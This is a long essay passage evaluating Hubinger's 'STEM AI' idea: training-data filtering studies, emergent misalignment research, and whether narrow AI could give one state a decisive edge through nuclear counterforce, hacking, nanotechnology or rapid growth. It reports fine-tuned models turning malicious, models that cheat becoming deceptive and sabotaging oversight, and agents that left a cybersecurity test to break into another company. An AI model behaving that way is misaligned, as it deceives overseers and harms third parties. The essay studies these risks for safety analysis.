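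Hubinger notes that this problem can arise whenever one learning system produces another, because a safety guarantee for the first does not automatically carry over to the second. He considers it particularly serious for STEM AI. Developers trust a STEM AI because there are things it doesn't think about, but they have no assurance that the systems it designs won't think about them.

One of his two remedies was to stop the model from doing any optimisation of its own, while still letting it recognise patterns and make predictions. Microscope AI relies on a similar condition, and in discussing it Hubinger doubted that prediction and optimisation can always be separated. A model that correctly answers which chess move is best has probably done some searching to find it. Inspectors would also need to detect the optimisation before the model became able to hide it. The restriction could also make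 engineering harder, since design is largely a search for the best candidate. Developers might have to put the search in ordinary code outside the model and use the model only to suggest candidates.

The other remedy allows optimisation as long as it is myopic. A myopic grid designer would score each program only by its power losses in the simulation, so it would have no reason to hide a feature that served some later purpose. This makes deliberate plots less likely, but the system might still choose the program that learns about households because that program scored best. Developers would have to inspect the system's inventions as well as the system itself, at least when those inventions can learn.

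### Specialised and general-purpose systems in mathematics

In 2020 there was encouraging evidence that a narrow technical AI could be good at science. That year DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods, after training on protein sequences and on structures that laboratories had measured. It did not need conversation or other ordinary human writing. Shah cited it as proof that a system can do some scientific work better than people without modelling them.

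Mathematics looked like another good subject for specialised systems. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and its geometry companion, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and used reinforcement learning to learn which steps led to valid proofs. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, general-purpose models solved five of the six problems and won gold, working from the ordinary English text within the competition's time limit. The problems differed between the two years, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

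AlphaProof was also not fully separate from general-purpose AI. DeepMind built it around a pre-trained language model and used another language model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on.

The Olympiad results are a bad sign for narrow technical AI because mathematics should be its strongest field. The answers don't depend on people, computers can check the proofs, and developers can generate unlimited practice problems. If specialised systems fall behind general ones even in mathematics, keeping an AI narrow may significantly limit what it can do.

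Human writing is a likely reason. Books, papers and online discussions contain many worked examples of reasoning, and a model that copies them doesn't have to discover how to reason. Shah expected that learning to reason from people would be much easier than learning without them, which might require something like rerunning evolution. A developer of narrow technical AI would have to give up most of this writing while rivals kept using it. Hubinger had asked whether a leading team could train STEM AI without losing its lead. In mathematics, that looks more doubtful now than it did in 2020.

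The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because AI companies have spent far more on general-purpose models than on specialised ones. Nobody knows how good a pure mathematics system would be with the same computing power and as many engineers. The results show which approach the companies found worth paying for, and they had commercial reasons to prefer a model that could also do other tasks, such as writing emails.

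Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other sciences. A protein's shape depends on physics and evolution, and human writing contains few worked examples of how to predict it, so specialised systems should be able to compete with general-purpose models more easily there than in mathematics. But a general-purpose model can run AlphaFold as a tool, so a laboratory can use both. A narrow technical AI that excels at one part of science might become a component of a general-purpose system.

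### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers might instead train a model on ordinary text with the parts about people removed. None of the studies below did exactly this, but they did remove other subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that knew little about biological weapons. They used relatively harmless facts about dangerous biology as a stand-in for knowledge of such weapons. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. Another version sent some of these documents to a small AI classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

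O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models scored at about chance on dangerous biology. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The ignorance was also fairly durable when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a system that permanently lacks certain knowledge.

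However, the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was given to them. They did well on a test in which each question came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A model with no prior knowledge of people might similarly soon learn about its operators from their instructions, error reports and complaints, unless the developers controlled everything it read after training.

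The results on retraining may not apply to knowledge of people either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good data, since the dangerous-biology dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about people is free and almost unlimited, so someone who stole a narrow technical AI could retrain it on novels and chat logs.

Knowledge of people may also be harder to filter out. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training does not reliably stop models from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies. Some knowledge about people is precise, such as the results of psychology experiments. But a model could learn what readers expect, or how somebody will react to bad news, from almost any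 document that one person wrote for another, so removing 8% of the documents would not be nearly enough.

More precise filters could help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model. Deleting whole documents was less effective, with a corresponding figure of about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and about as well as unfiltered models in other subjects.

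The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, so the larger models did not make up for the missing subject by learning it from the traces that remained. But the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford also report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a little of it. Technical writing contains many more traces of people than those documents did of French.

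The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and learned this better than an unfiltered model. A developer might therefore be able to teach a narrow technical AI to decline questions about people without first teaching it much about people. Neither experiment tests this, because both sets of models trained on ordinary web text and could learn about people from almost every page.

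### Narrow training with broad effects

A cheaper way to make a technical system is to fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on a small set of examples from one technical subject. This doesn't remove what the model has already learned about people, and it can change the model's behaviour far outside that subject.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

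Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. They measured misalignment with 44 unrelated questions, counting answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on bad car advice gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion when asked for quick ways to make money.

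Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. A reward carries much less information than a full written example, so they suspected that the training was activating something already in the model. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people may be able to interpret. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

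Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Somebody who deliberately gives bad car advice is probably unpleasant in other ways. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore strengthens that whole character, and the model's behaviour changes in every subject where that character would act differently.

Later work has confirmed the effect but shown that it varies. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments that produced it in three other model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used the same three kinds of advice on two models, but made ordinary chat half of the training data. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at a rate of 18%. *What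 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the damage varies across questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

The effect is also easy to reverse, at least in the form researchers have studied. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the measured misalignment from a model misaligned by training on insecure code. A developer who fine-tuned a model on correct science would have little reason to expect the problem, but developers can't always tell which answers are correct, especially at the edge of current knowledge. Wang and colleagues also studied models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the 44 questions, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

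Giving an AI system a narrow task does not make the system itself narrow. In July 2026, general-purpose agents that OpenAI had given a narrow cybersecurity test acted outside the test and broke into another company's systems, the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month.

These experiments could be reassuring about a system with no model of humans. If emergent misalignment works by strengthening a character that the model learned from human writing, a system that has never read about villains would have no such character to strengthen. Bad chemistry data might teach it only bad chemistry. But nobody has tested this, and the system could still have other problems. For example, it could develop the intermediate aims that worried Hubinger, such as acquiring resources, without imitating anybody.

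### Models trained only on technical data

Some models train on technical data alone, but they work in small fields. DeepMind trained the language model in its original AlphaGeometry, from 2024, from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated geometry examples, with no human proofs. Together with a program that makes logical deductions, the model solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. AlphaFold is similarly narrow. Neither system could design a battery, and nobody worries that AlphaGeometry will manipulate its users, so we can learn little from them about whether ignorance of people would make a more capable system safe.

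Broader scientific models have usually learned from text that people wrote. Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022, trained mostly on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. This is much closer to what a STEM AI would train on than a chatbot's data is, but scientific papers cover medicine, psychology and economics, and encyclopedias contain many biographies. No developer appears to have published a model that covers science and engineering broadly and has learned almost nothing about people.

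Researchers could compare two models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary data and the other on technical data with as much information about people removed as possible. They could test how well each model solved scientific problems, predicted human behaviour and got flawed designs past human reviewers. They would need to repeat the tests after both models had worked with people for a while, because the *Deep Ignorance* models could use facts they had never learned in training when those facts were included in their input.

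## Which technologies could give one group a decisive advantage?

Hubinger named protein folding and nanotechnology as sources of huge benefits, but he didn't say which inventions would let somebody dominate the world. Alexey Turchin's 2018 paper *Narrow AI Nanny* lists candidates including a way to win a nuclear war with little damage to the winner, cyberweapons, biological weapons, molecular nanotechnology, drone swarms and much cheaper manufacturing. Turchin counts any system without general intelligence as narrow, so he also lists mass surveillance and targeted propaganda, which a narrow technical AI could not provide because they depend on data about people.

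Whoever held one of these technologies would still have to deal with other states' nuclear weapons, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give way on the issues it cares about most, because Russia can threaten to escalate. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they also have little power over it. Biological weapons might give their owner a major strategic advantage, but they would not stop a nuclear-armed victim from retaliating.

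### Disarming a nuclear rival

A state deters nuclear attack with its second-strike force, the weapons it expects to have left after an enemy attacks. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, described three ways to defeat such a force. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim launched.

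States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, and owning more than an enemy is likely to destroy. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that new technology was making arsenals harder to hide and protect. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief based on the article, estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017 the chance was about 90%, mainly because of better navigation and guidance. Since accuracy is already so good, AI would probably help an attacker more by finding hidden weapons than by improving accuracy further.

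The hardest weapons to find are on submarines. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen for them, which is difficult because submarines are very quiet and the sea is noisy. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy described how AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites used to look for wakes.

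A narrow technical AI could also invent better instruments. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of superconductors, which are extremely sensitive to magnetic disturbances. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. AI is beginning to help researchers look for such materials, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. An AI trained only on crystals could therefore endanger submarines by making them easier to detect, even if its developers never gave it a military problem.

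Pruet and colleagues also ask what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The field would make a century's worth of progress in a decade. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went to sea, sensors would be decades ahead of what the submarines' designers expected.

However, an attacker would need a huge number of sensors or underwater drones to watch even part of the ocean, and would have to put some of them in waters that its rival patrols. The rival could sabotage them, jam their signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cited work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next 20 years.

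The Cold War offers some support to both sides. Lieber and Press note that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at tracking them between the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. But a disarming strike requires more than tracking submarines, and he doesn't think the United States could ever have destroyed all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

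Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which move from one hiding place to another. Satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data about these launchers than people can analyze. AI is well suited to finding patterns in this data, and even a rough location would reduce the area an attacker had to bomb. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, but sensors have improved greatly since.

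The owners of mobile launchers can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving the real launchers faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Decoys are a particular problem for a narrow technical AI, because it would have to recognise a deception without understanding the people behind it. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its improvements to surveillance.

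Missile defences have at most about half an hour to stop a missile fired between the United States and Russia or China. The missile travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound, and its owner can launch decoys with it. AI could predict its path, help to distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But distinguishing decoys requires data on what they look like, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. Adding a decoy is also usually cheaper than adding an interceptor. Winter-Levy mentioned American discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

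### The odds of destroying every weapon

Suppose a state keeps 200 nuclear weapons, each in a separate place, and an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that success or failure against one weapon doesn't affect the others, the chance that the attacker destroys them all is *p*^200.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
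|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 98% chance of destroying each target has only a 1.8% chance of destroying them all. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95% against each target.

An attacker can improve its odds by firing more than once. If each shot has an independent 90% chance of success, three shots have a 99.9% chance of destroying a silo. At the 9% chance per shot of 1985, the same result would have taken 74 shots per silo. This is why Lieber and Press think a strike could now plausibly eliminate 200 fixed silos. Extra shots help much less against a hidden launcher, because they may all be aimed at a decoy.

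Missile defence could also make an imperfect strike much more effective. Suppose that an attacker destroys each of 200 weapons with 98% probability, that every survivor launches one missile, and that defences stop 90% of those missiles. The defences reduce the chance that any particular weapon gets through from 2% to 0.2%, and raise the chance that none gets through from 1.8% to 67%. The strike would leave four missiles on average, which a defence might be able to handle even if it would be useless against all 200.

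The attacker would find it very hard to confirm that it had reached the required success rate. To be 95% confident that its method failed less than 0.05% of the time, it would need about 6,000 realistic trials with no failures. It could not rehearse the attack on a rival's real submarines or command networks, since the rival might think a war had begun. Simulations would help only as far as the attacker already understood the rival's defences.

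These calculations change if the weapons share a point of failure. Suppose all 200 weapons receive orders through one network. An attacker with a 90% chance of disabling the network would have a 90% chance of disarming the state, without finding any weapons. States build backups to avoid this. According to Lalwani, the American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

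The attacker may have a common point of failure too. Suppose it relies on one AI to locate all 200 weapons, with a 98% chance that the AI is right about all of them and a 2% chance that decoys have fooled it about every one. Each weapon still has a 98% chance of being destroyed, and an average of four still survive, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 1.8% to 98%. If the AI is wrong, all 200 survive, so the attacker's leaders would be risking their country on whether it was right. Lalwani doubted that a president would trust such a system enough to attack.

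Strategists disagree about whether a strike has to destroy all of a rival's weapons to be useful. The more common view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, a strategy based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could make American threats more believable without making victory certain. A rival might give way because it thought the United States would risk a war. But this would be a weaker advantage than world domination, since the rival could still do enormous damage.

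Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers. Winter-Levy also thinks there could be periods of vulnerability if AI improves faster than states can adapt. The danger depends largely on whether rivals notice the improvement. They would see someone filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, but they might not see an intelligence agency using better software to study data it already collects. A narrow technical AI might therefore be most dangerous when it makes existing equipment more useful.

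### Hacking and code-breaking

AI could help an attacker find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and break encryption. These are technical problems, and a computer can often check the results. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might disable early-warning systems or delay an order to retaliate, which would give it more time to find submarines and launchers.

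General-purpose models are already good enough at hacking to worry governments. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Pruet and colleagues give rapid progress in cybersecurity as an example of "spiky AI", meaning AI with extraordinary capabilities in narrow areas.

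But breaking into a company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, is much easier than disarming a state. A nuclear power's command networks are probably among its best protected. They use different software and radio frequencies, and some parts may not be digital at all. An attacker would need to stay inside them undetected, possibly for years, and then disable enough of them at once. Discovery could start a war. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and nobody knows which side will gain more from it. Even a successful attack might not affect a submarine commander who already had instructions to retaliate.

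Code-breaking could give a different kind of advantage. Turchin's main historical example is the bombe, a machine Alan Turing designed to help break Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It let the Allies read German messages without Germany knowing. Turchin thinks a state with a similar advantage today could learn where its enemies' weapons are and perhaps how to disable them.

A narrow technical AI might be very good at breaking codes, since modern codes depend on mathematics. Pruet and colleagues add that it could discover some secrets without stealing anything. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years until outside researchers found it independently. A good enough AI might similarly rediscover other secret algorithms or weapons physics. Pruet and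 colleagues distinguish these technological secrets from social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. A narrow technical AI would be much worse at guessing social secrets.

Breaking one code would not reveal everything. States can change their codes, avoid sending sensitive messages, or use a one-time pad, which no computer can break if both sides keep a truly random key secret and never reuse it. The attacker would also need people or another AI to work out what the messages meant. Knowing a rival's secrets could make a disarming strike much easier to plan, but the attacker would still have to carry it out.

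### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology means building materials and machines with precise control over their molecules, as living cells build proteins. An AI could design the molecules, predict how they fit together and plan the tools needed to make better tools. Turchin thinks the technology could produce self-replicating weapons that are too small to see and more destructive than nuclear weapons. It might also let a state make cheaper missiles, drones and sensors, which would help with the other routes to dominance.

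In 2017, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author tried to estimate how difficult this would be in an unpublished draft. They looked at nanotechnology that would be about as capable as the machinery in living cells. Their main example was fifty copies of John von Neumann, a mathematician who made important contributions to physics, computing and game theory. The copies would work in five teams with many laboratory technicians and other support staff. They also estimated the chances that an organisation with a large budget and a leader able to attract top researchers would succeed.

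| Who does the work | Time available | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty copies of von Neumann, with support staff | 25 years | 50% |
| Organisation with $10 billion | 10 years | 15% |
| Organisation with $10 billion | 25 years | 40% |
| Organisation with $20 billion | 50 years | 85% |

These estimates assume no improvement in AI algorithms after 2017, and those for the organisation also assume no large disruption to the world. Success means reaching a level of nanotechnology that would have given a group a decisive advantage in 2017. The authors thought the main obstacles were putting known pieces together, doing some difficult calculations and making the first tools. They expected the world's best scientists could overcome these with at most ten times the computing power Google used for research in 2016.

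The date in the definition matters because, according to a footnote, the same technology would not necessarily be decisive if engineers reached it gradually over several decades. Leaks, regulation and competition would make it harder for one group to get far ahead. The advantage would come from having the technology long before anyone else, so an AI that helped every laboratory equally might produce nanotechnology without making anyone dominant.

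The authors described their probabilities as rough and intuitive, with no formal model behind them. The estimates do show that they believed intelligence and time were the main things missing. Critics reply that extra intelligence becomes less useful once researchers are waiting for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Nanotechnology could be one of these fields, unless simulations become accurate enough to replace most laboratory work.

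The physics of molecular manufacturing is also disputed. In 2001, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers small enough to handle single atoms could not exist, because the fingers would also be made of atoms and would stick to what they moved. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, replied that he had not proposed such fingers, and that cells already build things with molecular machines. The US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

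Smalley's objection is less of a problem for the version in the 2017 draft, because living cells prove that machinery of that kind is possible, but they don't prove that engineers could turn it into a decisive weapon. Bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without taking over, and they face competitors, food shortages and immune systems. An artificial version would have to overcome similar obstacles, as well as people trying to stop it. Even an extremely destructive version might not let its owner rule the world if it couldn't also prevent nuclear retaliation.

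### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also become dominant by growing faster than its rivals for long enough. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, one growing by 30% a year and the other by 3%. After *t* years, the faster-growing economy is (1.30/1.03)^*t* times as large as the other, which is about three times as large after five years and ten times after ten.

Starting with a smaller share of the world economy would not delay a fast-growing country by much. A country with a quarter of world output, growing at 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, would match the rest of the world combined in just under five years and have 90% of the total after about 14. These results depend on the country sustaining its faster growth, and no other country matching it, for the whole period.

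Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks growth could be much faster than 30% if AI automated all production. Today, factory owners who build more machines also need more workers. If machines could build their own replacements and additional robot workers, the owners could keep reinvesting the output. Binder used US government records of what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow. He found that physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

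Binder assumes no new science. This is relevant to Hubinger's proposal because it suggests that an AI might bring more power by replacing workers than by inventing things. Binder also says that the growth of this industrial economy doesn't depend on automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A narrow technical AI that controlled robots in factories, mines and building sites could therefore provide much of what he describes, even though it could not do most jobs that involve people. But his argument starts with an AI that can do all human cognitive work. A narrower system would still need people to negotiate contracts, obtain permits and manage the human workers who built the first robots.

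Binder doesn't think a few such jobs would stop the expansion. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other jobs could move to that task, and production could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short. The earlier calculation of weak links, which didn't allow workers to move, gave a gain of only 3.6-fold. Either way, growth would eventually slow unless the AI learned the remaining tasks.

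Building the first robots would also take time. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* describes a slower start. Robot production has been doubling about every three years on average, and new factories would have to open before it could grow much faster. The current supply of precision gears would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, though Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers increase production.

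According to Binder, if a country's economy doubled every year, a two-year head start would let it produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. If the rival then grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay at four. This advantage would be valuable in a conventional war, but it would probably not be decisive against a nuclear-armed state.

The lead could keep growing if larger economies also grew faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility using the equation:

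*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. At any moment, the country's growth rate is *k* times its output. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, so they initially grow at 10% and 5% a year. After five years the larger country is three times as big as the smaller one, and after nine years it is 11 times as big. The equation gives the larger country infinite output after ten years, so it can't describe a real economy for that long, but it shows how a modest lead could grow.

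Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading group matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a larger group and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to be confident of outgrowing everyone else. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

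A country that stopped trading would lose access to goods it could not easily make, such as the machines that make computer chips. Forethought thinks the country might accept a temporary fall in output if growth would soon make up the loss. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

Forethought considers imitation a more serious obstacle. Companies in the leading country would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might help German workers build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales and catch spies and hackers. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only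 with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know them. The commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. These conditions are demanding, especially since Forethought's analysis leaves out military intervention. Other nuclear powers would have several years to notice that they were falling behind.

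Forethought also considers whether one company could do the same. In its example, a company has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If the company's factories and equipment doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimated that soon after AI becomes able to do human work, doubling would take about a year, though it later said a faster rate was more plausible. It still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

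Even if one country did outgrow the rest, its lead might not last, because others could catch up once its technology approached the limits of what is possible. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This would work only if the leader got there first and other countries let it keep what it claimed.

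### Combining the routes

Turchin thinks a decisive strategic advantage would probably require several kinds of narrow AI, along with the money and organisation to use them together. For example, a state might use code-breaking to find its rivals' weapons, better factories to build missiles and a cyberattack to delay retaliation. Turchin thought only the United States and China had the resources for such a project, and that one of their intelligence agencies was most likely to run it.

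Combining technologies makes some of the requirements easier to meet. In the earlier example, combining a disarming strike with missile defence raised the chance of complete success from 1.8% to 67%. However, each additional part has to be ready at the right time, and a failure in one could warn the rival. A narrow technical AI might supply most of the devices, but people would still have to work out how to coordinate the attack and how the rival would respond.

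Turchin expects any such advantage to last a year at most. He also points out that the state holding it may not know it is ahead. In 1947 the Soviet Union claimed that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which made it harder for the United States to judge the size of its lead. If two states are unsure of each other's strength, both may decide not to attack. A state with only a year to act could spend much of it trying to find out whether its lead was real.

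For this reason, Turchin thinks that a state would first need a large lead in intelligence gathering. Breaking an enemy's codes can reveal whether the enemy has a similar ability. The Allies could infer that Germany had nothing like the bombe, because German messages didn't mention one and Germany didn't switch to much harder codes. But a rival that discovered somebody was reading its messages might keep using the same codes to send false information. To recognise the deception, the state would need to understand the people sending the messages, which a narrow technical AI could not help with.

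## What stands between an invention and lasting dominance?

An AI that designs a better submarine detector gives its owner only a design. To dominate rivals, the owner still has to build detectors that work, keep the rivals from copying them, get a navy to use them well, and survive whatever the rivals do in response.

### Experiment and production

Simulations contain errors, so engineers have to test designs in the real world. Suppose a new sensor needs ten rounds of testing, each of which takes three months, and the engineers need the results of one round to plan the next. The programme would take two and a half years, however many laboratories worked on it. Better AI could shorten the programme without speeding up the experiments, by learning more from each round. If it needed only four rounds, the programme would take a year.

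Production can also cost far more than design. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had spent almost $2 billion by the end of 1945. About 4% of that went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and more than 80% went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. If an AI had given the United States a finished design in 1942, the country would still have had to build nearly all of those plants.

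Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, who think that forecasters often predict nanotechnology or fast spacecraft on the grounds that AI will become more capable, with little analysis of how hard the technology would be to build. They recommend exploratory engineering, which means working out on paper what it would take to build something that nobody can build yet, and stating what the AI is assumed to be able to do.

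There is some direct evidence about how much AI helps with laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

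The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

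The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

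We can infer even less from the result about experts or states. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which an expert would be more likely to notice. A state weapons programme would also have experienced technicians and much more than eight weeks. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real project, because participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the greatest harm the best systems could do.

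Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. A narrow technical AI might be an even worse teacher than the models in the trial. It would probably be more useful to experts, who can ask precise questions, or in a laboratory where it controlled the robots.

### Imitation

Rivals can steal a design, or work it out themselves once they know it is possible. Nobody knows how long a weapon designed by AI would remain unique, but several organisations have measured how long leads in AI itself last. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines more than 50 tests into one score for each model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anybody can download and run open-weight models, so their progress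 gives an idea of how soon a capability becomes available to everyone.

| Lead | Length | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top model over the next model to overtake it | About 7 weeks (median) | After GPT-4, to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
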